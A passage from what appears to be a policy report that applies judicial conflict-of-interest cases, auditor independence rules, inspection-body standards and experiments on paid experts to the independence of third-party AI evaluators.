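The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) on the second reason alone. The mayor of Monroeville, Ohio, fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences and kept nothing for himself. But his court's fines, costs and fees supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968. When a new law threatened this income, the village hired a management consultant. Its police chief regularly charged people under village ordinances instead of state law where he could, which kept the fines in the village. The Court held that a mayor who had to keep such a village solvent was not an impartial judge.

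Ohio proposed keeping the arrangement with two safeguards. Drivers could ask to disqualify a particular mayor for prejudice, and they could have a completely new trial in a county court. The Court answered that a driver should not have to prove special prejudice when the incentive was present in every case, and that the chance of a later reversal did not make the mayor less eager to convict. Its reasoning about retrials is less persuasive for AI evaluation, because nobody has a right to an impartial first test in the way a defendant has a right to a fair first trial, and a prompt repeat by another group could correct a finding before anyone relied on it.

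Justice Byron White dissented because the mayor had no direct financial stake. He was unwilling to assume that mayors would break their oaths often enough to justify a general ban, and preferred to decide case by case. His approach would have let honest mayors keep hearing cases, but every defendant would have had to object separately to the same budget.

In *Cain v. White* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit applied *Ward* to professional judges in New Orleans. Former defendants in the case had spent between six days and two weeks in jail for failing to pay fines and fees. The judges of the criminal district court controlled a Judicial Expense Fund that paid for their secretaries, law clerks, court reporters and supplies, though not for their own salaries. About a quarter of the fund came from fines and fees, and each judge could draw $250,000 a year from it for staff.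 When collections fell, the criminal district court cut services and salaries and left jobs unfilled, and the judges tried to collect more. The Fifth Circuit held that the judges could not impartially decide whether a defendant was able to pay, but said it was not suggesting they had given in to the temptation.

Six days later, a different Fifth Circuit panel decided *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019). Magistrate Judge Harry Cantrell set bail in 100 to 150 hearings a week and required a financial guarantee from about half the people he saw. Almost everyone who could provide one bought a commercial bond, and 1.8% of the bond's value went to the same fund. Adrian Caliste spent more than two weeks in jail while he raised the money for a $5,000 bond, from which the fund would have received $90. That amount would have made almost no difference to anyone's staff, but all bond fees together supplied 20–25%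 of the fund's spending.

Cantrell argued that he personally received none of the money and had only one of 13 votes on how to spend it, a smaller say than the mayor of Xenia had. The Fifth Circuit concluded that he still had a direct interest in the fund, because a judge without staff has to do the staff's work or leave it undone, and an elected judge who cannot do the job may lose it. The panel distinguished federal judges, who also impose fines but have no say in how the government spends them and notice no effect on their own offices.

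| Case | Where the money went | Size of the income | The judge's role in the budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tumey* (1927) | The mayor and the village | $12 per conviction and about $100 a month for the mayor | Chief executive | Unconstitutional |
| *Dugan* (1928) | The city's general fund | No share given | One of five commissioners, with no executive duties | Allowed |
| *Ward* (1972) | The village | 37–51% of revenue | Chief executive | Unconstitutional |
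| *Cain* (2019) | The judges' expense fund | About 25% of the fund | The judges had exclusive control | Unconstitutional |
| *Caliste* (2019) | The same fund | 20–25% of its spending | One of 13 votes | Unconstitutional |

An organisation's budget can therefore disqualify its members even when none of them gains personally. This depends on how much of the budget depends on their decisions and how closely they are involved in running it. None of these courts set a percentage, and the *Cain* panel stressed that it was judging the whole situation.

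By this reasoning, a non-profit evaluator that gets a quarter of its budget from one lab has a conflict of interest even if its staff earn fixed salaries. The director who must raise the money resembles the mayor of Monroeville. A researcher with no role in the finances is closer to the mayor of Xenia, unless losing the lab's support would cost that researcher their job. An evaluator that refuses cash still has a conflict if it cannot work without the lab's free computing or permission, because the court in *Caliste* counted staff and office supplies as benefits too. The comparison is limited because these judges were deciding whether people went to jail, and the Constitution holds that decision to a stricter standard than it would a technical report.

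An earlier Fifth Circuit case, described in *Caliste*, is even closer to the client-pays model, in which the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. Some Mississippi justices of the peace earned more when people filed more cases in their courts. Their pay did not depend on the verdict, but police officers and creditors could take their cases to a friendlier court. In 1981 the Fifth Circuit held that this pay arrangement was unconstitutional, although it assumed that many of the justices were honest. A lab that can take its next test elsewhere gives an evaluator the same reason to be lenient, even if it pays the same fee whatever the evaluator finds.

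Recusal would not have helped in New Orleans, because all the judges drew on the same fund. The *Caliste* panel suggested that the only remedy might be to separate the money the court brought in from the fund that supported it. Louisiana later passed a law intended to remove the conflict, according to WWNO, a New Orleans radio station.

### Investigating and deciding

US courts are more willing to let one body both investigate and judge. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), Wisconsin's medical board investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions. It suspected that he had practised under another name, shared fees and let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. After hearing witnesses in a closed session, the board planned a second hearing to decide whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the second hearing because it thought the board could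 not fairly rule on charges from its own investigation.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest and held that combining the two roles does not, "without more", violate due process. Judges do something similar when they find enough evidence to issue an arrest warrant and later preside at the trial. The board could hear Larkin's side and clear him without admitting a mistake, because it had found only probable cause for a case against him. The Court expressly contrasted this with cases in which a judge has money at stake, where experience shows the risk of bias is too high.

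The Court also had practical reasons, noting that many agencies combine these functions and that no single rule would suit them all. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* describes *Withrow* as the main reason lawyers have accepted the combination for decades. Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call the decision "embarrassingly poorly reasoned" and object that agencies routinely depart from neutrality in ways that would be unconstitutional in a court. Their objection has some force, since an investigator can become attached to a theory without having a financial stake in it. But this risk is easier to reduce than the risk from a shared financial interest. After the lower court's ruling, the Wisconsin board began assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others out of it.

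An evaluation group that looks for a flaw in a model and then judges how serious it is combines roles in much the same way. This is acceptable under *Withrow*'s reasoning, particularly if the lab can respond before the group reaches its conclusion. A large enough group could also have different staff judge the flaw's seriousness. The Court treated separately the case of an official who reviews their own earlier decision, which it said raised problems that Larkin's case did not. An evaluator is in that position when they must decide whether they were right to approve a safeguard.

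## Independence rules for financial auditors

A company listed on a US stock exchange pays the accountants who check its accounts, much as a lab may pay its evaluator. The fee cannot depend on the result, so an auditor has less reason to be biased than the Ohio mayor who earned $12 for each conviction. But a company that dislikes the result can hire a different auditor the next year. For about ninety years, regulators have allowed this conflict but restricted other sources of bias, including the auditor's shares, relatives, side contracts and next job.

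### Paid by the company, working for investors

Congress considered having government employees audit companies when it drafted the Securities Act of 1933, which made companies publish audited accounts before selling shares to the public. Early drafts had called for an audit only where there was doubt about a company's statements, according to George P. Fritz, who curated an online gallery for the SEC Historical Society. Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York accountants' society, spoke for the profession at a Senate hearing. When a senator asked who audited the auditors, Carter replied, "Our conscience," according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. Congress chose private accountants, and the companies they audit have paid them ever since.

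People later disagreed about what that choice meant. Some argued that auditors do better work when managers trust them, and that treating auditors as agents of the government would destroy that trust. The introduction to a legislative history by Wiesen (1978) concludes that both sides had overstated the decision's importance.

In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained whom an auditor works for. A routine tax inspection of the oil company Amerada Hess found $7,830 in questionable payments. The IRS then demanded the papers in which Amerada's auditor had estimated how much extra tax the company might owe. Amerada told the auditor to refuse, and an appeals court protected the papers because it feared companies would otherwise confide less in their auditors.

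The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the tax authorities. A lawyer's working papers have some protection because a lawyer must present the client's case in the best possible light. The Court said that an auditor, by contrast, has "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship" and owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors, its shareholders and the investing public. It called this a "public watchdog" function.

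The Court also explained that companies would keep talking to their auditors because an auditor cannot issue a clean opinion if managers hold back information. The auditor must instead publish a qualified or adverse opinion, or decline to give one, and any of these warns investors. AI evaluators usually have less leverage, because a lab can often release a model without a clean opinion and may be able to redact an evaluator's complaint about withheld information. Transluce's promise to report what access it requested from OpenAI, and what it received, is roughly equivalent to a qualified opinion.

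Auditors have a duty to the public, but they still have an incentive to please the client. The watchdog group POGO, in *Accounting's Big Lie*, calls the auditor's position a fundamental conflict of interest. The rest of the rules are meant to make the duty outweigh the incentive.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. Independence in fact means freedom from actual bias. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) explained that regulators have to infer whether an auditor is biased from outward circumstances. Appearance also matters because investors who doubt the auditor will not rely on the accounts, even if the accounts are accurate.

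Rule 2-01(b) of the SEC's Regulation S-X combines the two. An accountant is not independent of a client if they are not capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the engagement. They also fail the test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they were not capable of it. The SEC considers every relationship between the accountant and the client, including those unconnected with the accounts. It begins with four questions:

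- Does the relationship create a mutual or conflicting interest between the accountant and the client?
- Does it put the accountant in the position of auditing their own work?
- Does it result in the accountant acting as a manager or employee of the client?
- Does it put the accountant in the position of an advocate for the client?

The SEC had planned to write these questions into the rule itself. Some commenters found them too general, so the SEC put them in an introductory note instead.

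The reasonable investor resembles the informed observer whom courts imagine, except that the investor stands to lose money if the audit is wrong. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be an informed person whom the model could harm, not the lab that arranged the test.

Rule 2-01(c) lists ties that always rule out independence. Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, stressed that complying with the list is "necessary but not sufficient" (Munter (2022), in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*). The general test still applies to anything the list allows. Auditors therefore cannot argue that a specific limit in the list narrows the general test, as one did for judges in *Liteky*, a result that troubled Justice Kennedy.

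In practice, firms may still focus more on the list than on the general test. Munter complained that some treated the list as a checklist, and counted only four SEC cases in a decade that rested mainly on the general test. Two of these, both from 2016, involved Ernst & Young. In one, a partner spent more than $100,000 on travel and entertainment with a client's finance chief, and the two became close friends. In the other, a partner on an audit team was in a romantic relationship with the client's chief accounting officer. The firm paid $9.3 million to settle both. The list doesn't mention friendship or romance with a client's staff, so the SEC could bring these cases only under the general test.

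### Enron and Arthur Andersen

By 1999, the five largest accounting firms were earning more than $15 billion a year in the United States from consulting and similar services. This was about half of their revenue, up from 13% in 1981. Some commenters urged the SEC to stop auditors from selling any other services to the companies they audited. After nearly 3,000 comment letters and four days of hearings, the SEC banned only certain services and made companies disclose what they paid for the rest.

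One of the first disclosures came from Enron, an energy-trading company that had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly checking its own results. Enron's chief accounting officer was a former Andersen auditor.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that its accounting was aggressive and thought the fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen removed Carl Bass, one of its technical experts, from Enron matters after he had objected to some of the company's accounting and Enron had complained about him.

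Enron used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In October 2001 it announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. It then cut its reported profits for the previous four years by more than $500 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. Employees of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had meanwhile shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. Little of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions.

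Enron's fees do not prove that consulting corrupted the audit, because the audit fee alone gave Andersen a reason to keep the client. Researchers still disagree about how much non-audit fees affect auditors. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing it. The pressure to keep the client fell mainly on the Houston office and the partner in charge of the account. Someone assessing a large evaluator, such as Accenture, should therefore ask who inside the firm depends on the lab's business, even if the lab supplies little of the firm's total revenue.

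### What the American rules forbid

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The SEC wrote the Act's independence provisions into Rule 2-01 in 2003, in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*.

An audit firm may not own any direct investment in a client, however small. The ban also covers the audit team, the people who supervise it, partners in the lead partner's office, and senior staff who provide the client with ten or more hours of non-audit services. It applies to their spouses and dependants too. Until 2000, it applied to every partner in the firm. Anyone covered who inherits a client's shares must sell them within 30 days of learning about them and gaining the right to sell.

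The SEC has continued to narrow independence rules that covered harmless ties. When it amended Rule 2-01 in 2020, it gave the example of a partner in Atlanta who was still repaying student loans she took out before joining her firm. Under the old rule, her loans could have prevented a colleague in the same office from auditing the lender.

An audit firm also loses its independence if a spouse, parent, child or sibling of someone covered by the rule works for the client in a job that can influence the client's accounts. A person who moves from the client to the audit firm may not help audit any period when they worked for the client.

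A cooling-off period applies when an auditor moves to a client. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, the firm can continue as auditor only if that person did no significant work on the audit during the year before the current audit began. Otherwise the firm loses the client, which gives it an incentive to watch for such moves. A similar rule would give the same incentive to an AI evaluator whose staff often leave for labs.

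Auditors may not charge a contingent fee, meaning a fee that depends on a particular finding or result. Audit partners may not receive pay for selling a client other services. According to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of staff answers, an auditor may appear to have a stake in a client's financial success if the client leaves a large sum unpaid for a long time. The answers also quote a 1989 letter to Arthur Andersen about profit-sharing ventures, in which the SEC warned that a shared interest impairs independence even if the audit is objective.

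The rule prohibits ten kinds of non-audit service:

- bookkeeping and preparing financial statements
- designing or installing financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal audit work
- management functions
- human resources work, such as recruiting executives
- broker-dealer, investment advisory and investment banking services
- legal services
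- expert services in support of the client's legal or regulatory position

An auditor may provide the first five services if it can reasonably conclude that the results will not be part of what it audits. But the SEC staff presume that they will be, even when the work concerns only a small part of the business. They would not let an auditor translate a client's filings, because choosing words means making decisions for managers. An auditor may also lose its independence by bidding for prohibited work that would start after the audit ends, since its staff would have a reason to please the client in the meantime. An evaluator that hoped to win a contract to deploy a lab's models would have a similar reason to please the lab.

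Audit partners must also rotate off their clients. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work must leave an engagement after five years and stay off it for five. Other audit partners may serve seven years, followed by two years off. If a partner moves to another audit firm and keeps the client, the earlier years still count, because the rule is meant to have someone new examine the client's accounts. Firms with fewer than five public clients and fewer than ten partners are exempt if the audit regulator reviews those engagements at least every three years. A similar exemption could suit AI evaluation, where some groups have only a handful of people with the necessary skills.

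Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice of a listed company's auditor from managers to an audit committee, which appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. The committee's members are directors who take no consulting fees from the company. They must approve every service the auditor provides in advance and cannot leave that judgment to managers. The SEC staff do not accept a policy that approves every service below a certain price.

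This works reasonably well for audits because directors represent shareholders, who lose money if the accounts are false. A lab's directors do not represent the people a dangerous model could harm, and they might share its managers' wish for a quick release.

Under the American rules, an audit firm with good internal controls may escape the consequences of an accidental breach that it promptly corrects. Otherwise, Munter wrote, no safeguard can make up for a violation. The client may then have to pay for a new audit.

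### Five threats to independence

International standards give firms more discretion. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes a code of ethics that many countries base their own rules on. Under the code, accountants look for five types of threat to independence.

| Threat | What could go wrong | An example from AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the accountant's judgment | An evaluator needs the lab's fee to pay its staff |
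| Self-review | The accountant fails to assess properly earlier work on which they now rely | An evaluator tests a safeguard it helped to design |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's position so far that they lose objectivity | An evaluator defends a lab's safety record to legislators while testing its models |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic or too accepting | An evaluator has worked beside the lab's staff for months |
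| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | A lab hints that a harsh report will end the evaluator's access |

Andersen's work for Enron arguably involved four of these: self-interest from the fees, self-review from the internal audit work, familiarity from having former colleagues at Enron, and intimidation from the complaint about Bass.

The accountant must identify each threat and judge whether it is at an acceptable level. A threat is at an acceptable level if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the accountant was still complying with the code. If the threat is too great, the accountant can end the tie, apply a safeguard, or turn down the work. A safeguard is an action that effectively reduces the threat, such as moving someone off the team or having an uninvolved accountant review the work.

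Some threats are too serious for safeguards to address. For example, the code bans audit team members from holding direct financial interests in the client. It also bans a firm from providing a listed audit client with any service that might lead it to review its own work, even if the amounts involved are small.

This approach covers far more situations than a list can, including the threat of losing access, which involves no payment and is not on the American list. Its weakness is that the firm usually judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The American approach avoids that problem for the ties it lists, but it can force out an auditor whom the tie would never have influenced.

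In 2025 IESBA issued matching standards for people who check companies' sustainability reports. Non-accountants can use them too, which suggests that the five threats are not specific to financial accounts.

### When one client pays too much

The IESBA Code also limits how much of a firm's income may come from one audit client. The strict limit, 15%, applies to clients in which the public has a particular interest, such as listed companies, banks and insurers. If such a client supplies more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. If the review would be an effective safeguard, the firm must arrange it. The client or the firm must also publicly disclose the firm's dependence on the client's fees.

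After five consecutive years above 15%, the firm must resign. It may stay only if there is a compelling public-interest reason, a regulator or professional body agrees, and an outside accountant reviews each later audit before publication. For other clients, the limit is 30% for five years, after which the firm must have an outside review instead of resigning.

The European Union has a similar limit in Regulation 537/2014. If one client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee, which considers an outside review. If the share stays above 15%, the committee may let the firm continue for at most two more years.

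Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year in total. In the first year, one listed client pays it $2.8 million.

| Year | Client's fees | Share of firm's total | IESBA Code | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.8 million | 14% | No action | No action |
| 2 | $3.2 million | 16% | First year over the limit | First year over the limit |
| 3 | $3.6 million | 18% | The firm considers an outside review before issuing its opinion, and the dependence becomes public | Second year over the limit |
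| 4 | $3.6 million | 18% | Third year over the limit | The firm tells the audit committee, which considers an outside review |
| 5 | $3.6 million | 18% | Fourth year over the limit | The committee may allow the firm to continue |
| 6 | $3.6 million | 18% | The firm issues its last opinion, unless the exception applies | The last year that the committee can allow |

The firm could avoid resigning by bringing this client's share of its total fees below 15%. It could find new clients who bring in more than $4 million, since $3.6 million is 15% of $24 million. Or it could do less work for this client, whose fees would have to fall below about $2.9 million if the other clients still paid $16.4 million.

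An AI evaluator that earned all its income from labs in equal parts would need at least seven paying labs to stay under a 15% limit, because six would each supply 16.7%. Few evaluators could find seven labs that train advanced models and want to pay for outside tests. The limit would therefore push evaluators towards grants or public money, or out of business. It would also miss free computing and model access unless the rule counted these as fees. Enron supplied only a tiny share of Andersen's revenue, which shows that a large consulting firm could easily meet the limit while one of its offices depended on a lab. The IESBA Code deals with this separately by requiring firms to assess the threat when a client supplies a large part of one partner's or one office's revenue.

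The EU regulation also caps what an auditor may charge a client for non-audit work. Once an auditor has sold a client such services for three consecutive years, its fees for them may not exceed 70% of its average audit fee over the previous three years. Enron paid Andersen $27 million for non-audit work. If its audit fee had held steady at $25 million, the cap would have been $17.5 million.

The same regulation requires the audit firm, not only the partner, to leave after ten years. A member state may extend this to 20 years if the client holds a public tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The firm must then stay away for four years. The United States has never required firms to rotate. Rotation prevents a firm from expecting fees from the same client indefinitely, but the new auditor has to learn the business from the beginning, and the system works only if several competent firms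 are available. Changing AI evaluators would lose less knowledge if labs had to give the new evaluator the previous one's records.

### Who inspects the auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, and inspects and disciplines the firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and other firms at least every three years. Inspectors select particular audits and check whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board publishes the failings they find in individual audits, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

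The board pays for most of this with an annual levy on public companies and broker-dealers under section 109 of the Act. It divides the companies' share among them by market value. For 2026 the levy is $306 million, with companies paying $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*). A company cannot choose its inspector or withhold the money after a bad report, so the inspectors' funding does not depend on their findings, although the auditors they inspect still depend on clients' fees.

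The board has much less protection from the government. The SEC must approve the board's budget and levy (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has been able to dismiss board members without showing misconduct. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

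In January 2026 the SEC approved a budget of $362 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before, and reduced the levy by 18.4%. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, as CFO Dive reported. SEC chair Paul Atkins said that the new salaries were closer to "the ethos of public service" and that the board's mission "remains crucial". Hamilton wanted to deny Congress this power over judges' pay. The White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to money from the levy, so the board had to set aside $20.6 million in 2026.

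The board has since begun to change how it supervises auditors. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month, the board proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which was meant to represent the investors audits protect (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

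In November the PCAOB approved a strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. It intends to find audit failings faster and focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That enforcement policy would be a poor fit for AI evaluation, because a careless test of a dangerous model may cause no visible damage until it is too late to correct.

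The levy is still the most useful part of this system for AI regulators to copy. It would need to come with a guaranteed minimum budget and fixed terms for board members. Otherwise, a government that wanted faster AI development could weaken the inspectors as easily as a lab could.

### Grading inspection bodies by independence

Engineering standards take another approach. Organisations that inspect lifts, pressure vessels and other equipment often seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard. Its 2012 edition requires every inspection body to be impartial and forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences their results. It then sorts the bodies into three types:

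- A Type A body is independent of everyone involved. It does not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects. It also has no link, through ownership, management or contract, to an organisation that does so and could influence the result.
- A Type B body is part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. Its inspectors have a separate reporting line and do not design, make or use the items themselves.
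- A Type C body may design or supply the same items that it inspects, and may work for outside customers. It must keep the two activities apart, and the same person generally may not do both for one item.

A lower grade of independence is therefore acceptable, but the body must disclose it. Clients and regulators can then decide which type a job requires. A factory might use a Type B body for routine checks but be legally required to use a Type A body for a boiler that could explode.

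A lab's internal safety team could resemble a Type B body if it reported to someone outside the product teams. Goodfire would be closer to Type C if it also assessed the models it is helping OpenAI train. METR is closest to Type A, and a fee would not change that as long as the contract gave the lab no influence over the result. But the ban on using the inspected item fits AI poorly. METR used Anthropic's models to analyse data for its study of Anthropic, and an evaluator that avoided every model it might have to test would work more slowly than the lab it was assessing. An AI version of the standard could allow ordinary use and forbid a commercial interest in the model's success. Accenture, which helps deploy Anthropic's models, would then not qualify as Type A for testing them.

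## What experiments show about paid and chosen evaluators

Rules for judges and auditors assume that people tend to favour whoever pays or appoints them. The case for applying such rules to AI evaluators depends on how strong that tendency is, and on whether paying or appointing people differently weakens it. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to a client or pay scheme, because the groups should then be alike in other respects. These experiments involve pollution auditors, forensic psychologists, accountants and students.

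### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many high-pollution plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a certified private auditor every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to both the plant and the state regulator. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certificate, and no auditor may work for the same plant more than three years in a row.

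Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, most of them textile factories. A random 240 stayed under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
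- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was too little to cover proper measurements at most plants.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

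Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

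The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

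Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks all began together, and the sample was too small to test them separately, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also expected the effect of each part to depend on the others. An auditor can take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody re-checks the readings. A reputation for leniency can still help an auditor win work if plants choose their auditors, even when someone re-checks a few readings.

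There is some separate evidence on two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. At plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after a recent re-check, which is tentative evidence that re-checks help by themselves. There is no comparable evidence on the central pool alone, so the experiment does not support a pooled fund for AI evaluation without the other parts.

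The 80% figure from Gujarat may not carry over to AI evaluation. Many of the auditors there seem to have invented readings, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. A reform that reduces fabrication may do less to keep an evaluator from stopping its attacks on a safeguard slightly too early. Pollution readings are also easy to re-check, because a second team can use the same equipment at the same chimney, whereas two competent AI evaluators could disagree about how serious a failure is.

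### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

In American court cases about whether a sex offender is too dangerous to release, the prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists. Field studies have found that these experts tend to score the same offender differently, each in favour of the side that hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible explanations. Lawyers may pick experts who already agree with them, or experts may start to favour a side once it has hired them. Murrie and Boccaccini call the second tendency adversarial allegiance.

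Daniel Murrie and colleagues deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to test for allegiance to the side that hired them, as they reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). The experts received free training in two risk-assessment tools and agreed to return and score case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer then briefed them for about 15 minutes. He told a random half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. Everyone scored the same offenders, and only four of the 108 guessed that the case was fake.

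One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, depends a good deal on the scorer's judgement. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. On the Static-99, a more standardised tool, the differences were in the same direction but smaller.

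The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defence's experts did. Not every expert showed bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Neither experience nor specialty predicted who would. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public employees named private practitioners, and older and younger experts named each other. People who see bias mainly in other groups are poorly placed to decide whether they should recuse themselves.

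The experiment shows that hiring alone can shift an expert's judgement, but the choice of expert may also matter. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Strong opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence and more likely to refuse such cases from either side, while supporters were more willing to take them from either side. A lab that picks its own evaluator could choose someone sympathetic, and working for the lab could then make that person more so. If a third party assigned evaluators, the lab would lose that choice, but sympathetic people might still be the most likely to volunteer.

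Later experiments are less consistent. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them that they were working for the defence, for a party supporting the prosecution, or for the court. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's account than those on the prosecution's side did. The sample was smaller than the planned 206, and more than half of the participants were students. The pay was a voucher worth €5 or €7, so any loyalty to the client was probably weak.

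Otzipka and Volbert also tried to reduce the bias by having half the participants compare rival explanations in a structured table, but this made no significant difference. They describe similar failures in earlier work, including one set of experiments in which instructions to weigh evidence for both sides did not help. In another set, letters from opposing parties produced no allegiance. In a further study, allegiance appeared mainly when the evidence was ambiguous.

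Allegiance therefore seems most likely where an evaluator has discretion, which is consistent with Davis's emphasis on judgement. An evaluator hired by the lab and an outside evaluator might reach the same overall verdict and differ only in which evidence they put in the summary, so comparing only their verdicts would miss the bias.

### Estimates made in private

An expert who knows the truth may deliberately bias a report to please a client. If so, the bias should disappear when the client isn't watching and the expert is rewarded for accuracy. Moore and colleagues tested this in 2010 with three experiments, only the first of which involved professional auditors.

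In that experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms considered five hypothetical problems to which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Half read that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor considering a stake in it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%. When the auditors gave their own view of the right figures, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

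The eight-point gap is modest, but real clients and fees might produce a larger one. The auditors had only read a sentence about an imaginary client. They also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The private estimates come from the other two experiments, in which members of the public played the roles. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four, each made up of a company's buyer, its seller, and an agent for each of them. The agents gave their clients a report on the company's value, then gave the experimenter a private estimate that the clients would never see. Agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the figure given by a panel of experts.

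The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted these estimates, the sellers' agents said it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents said it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. They were thus aware of only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

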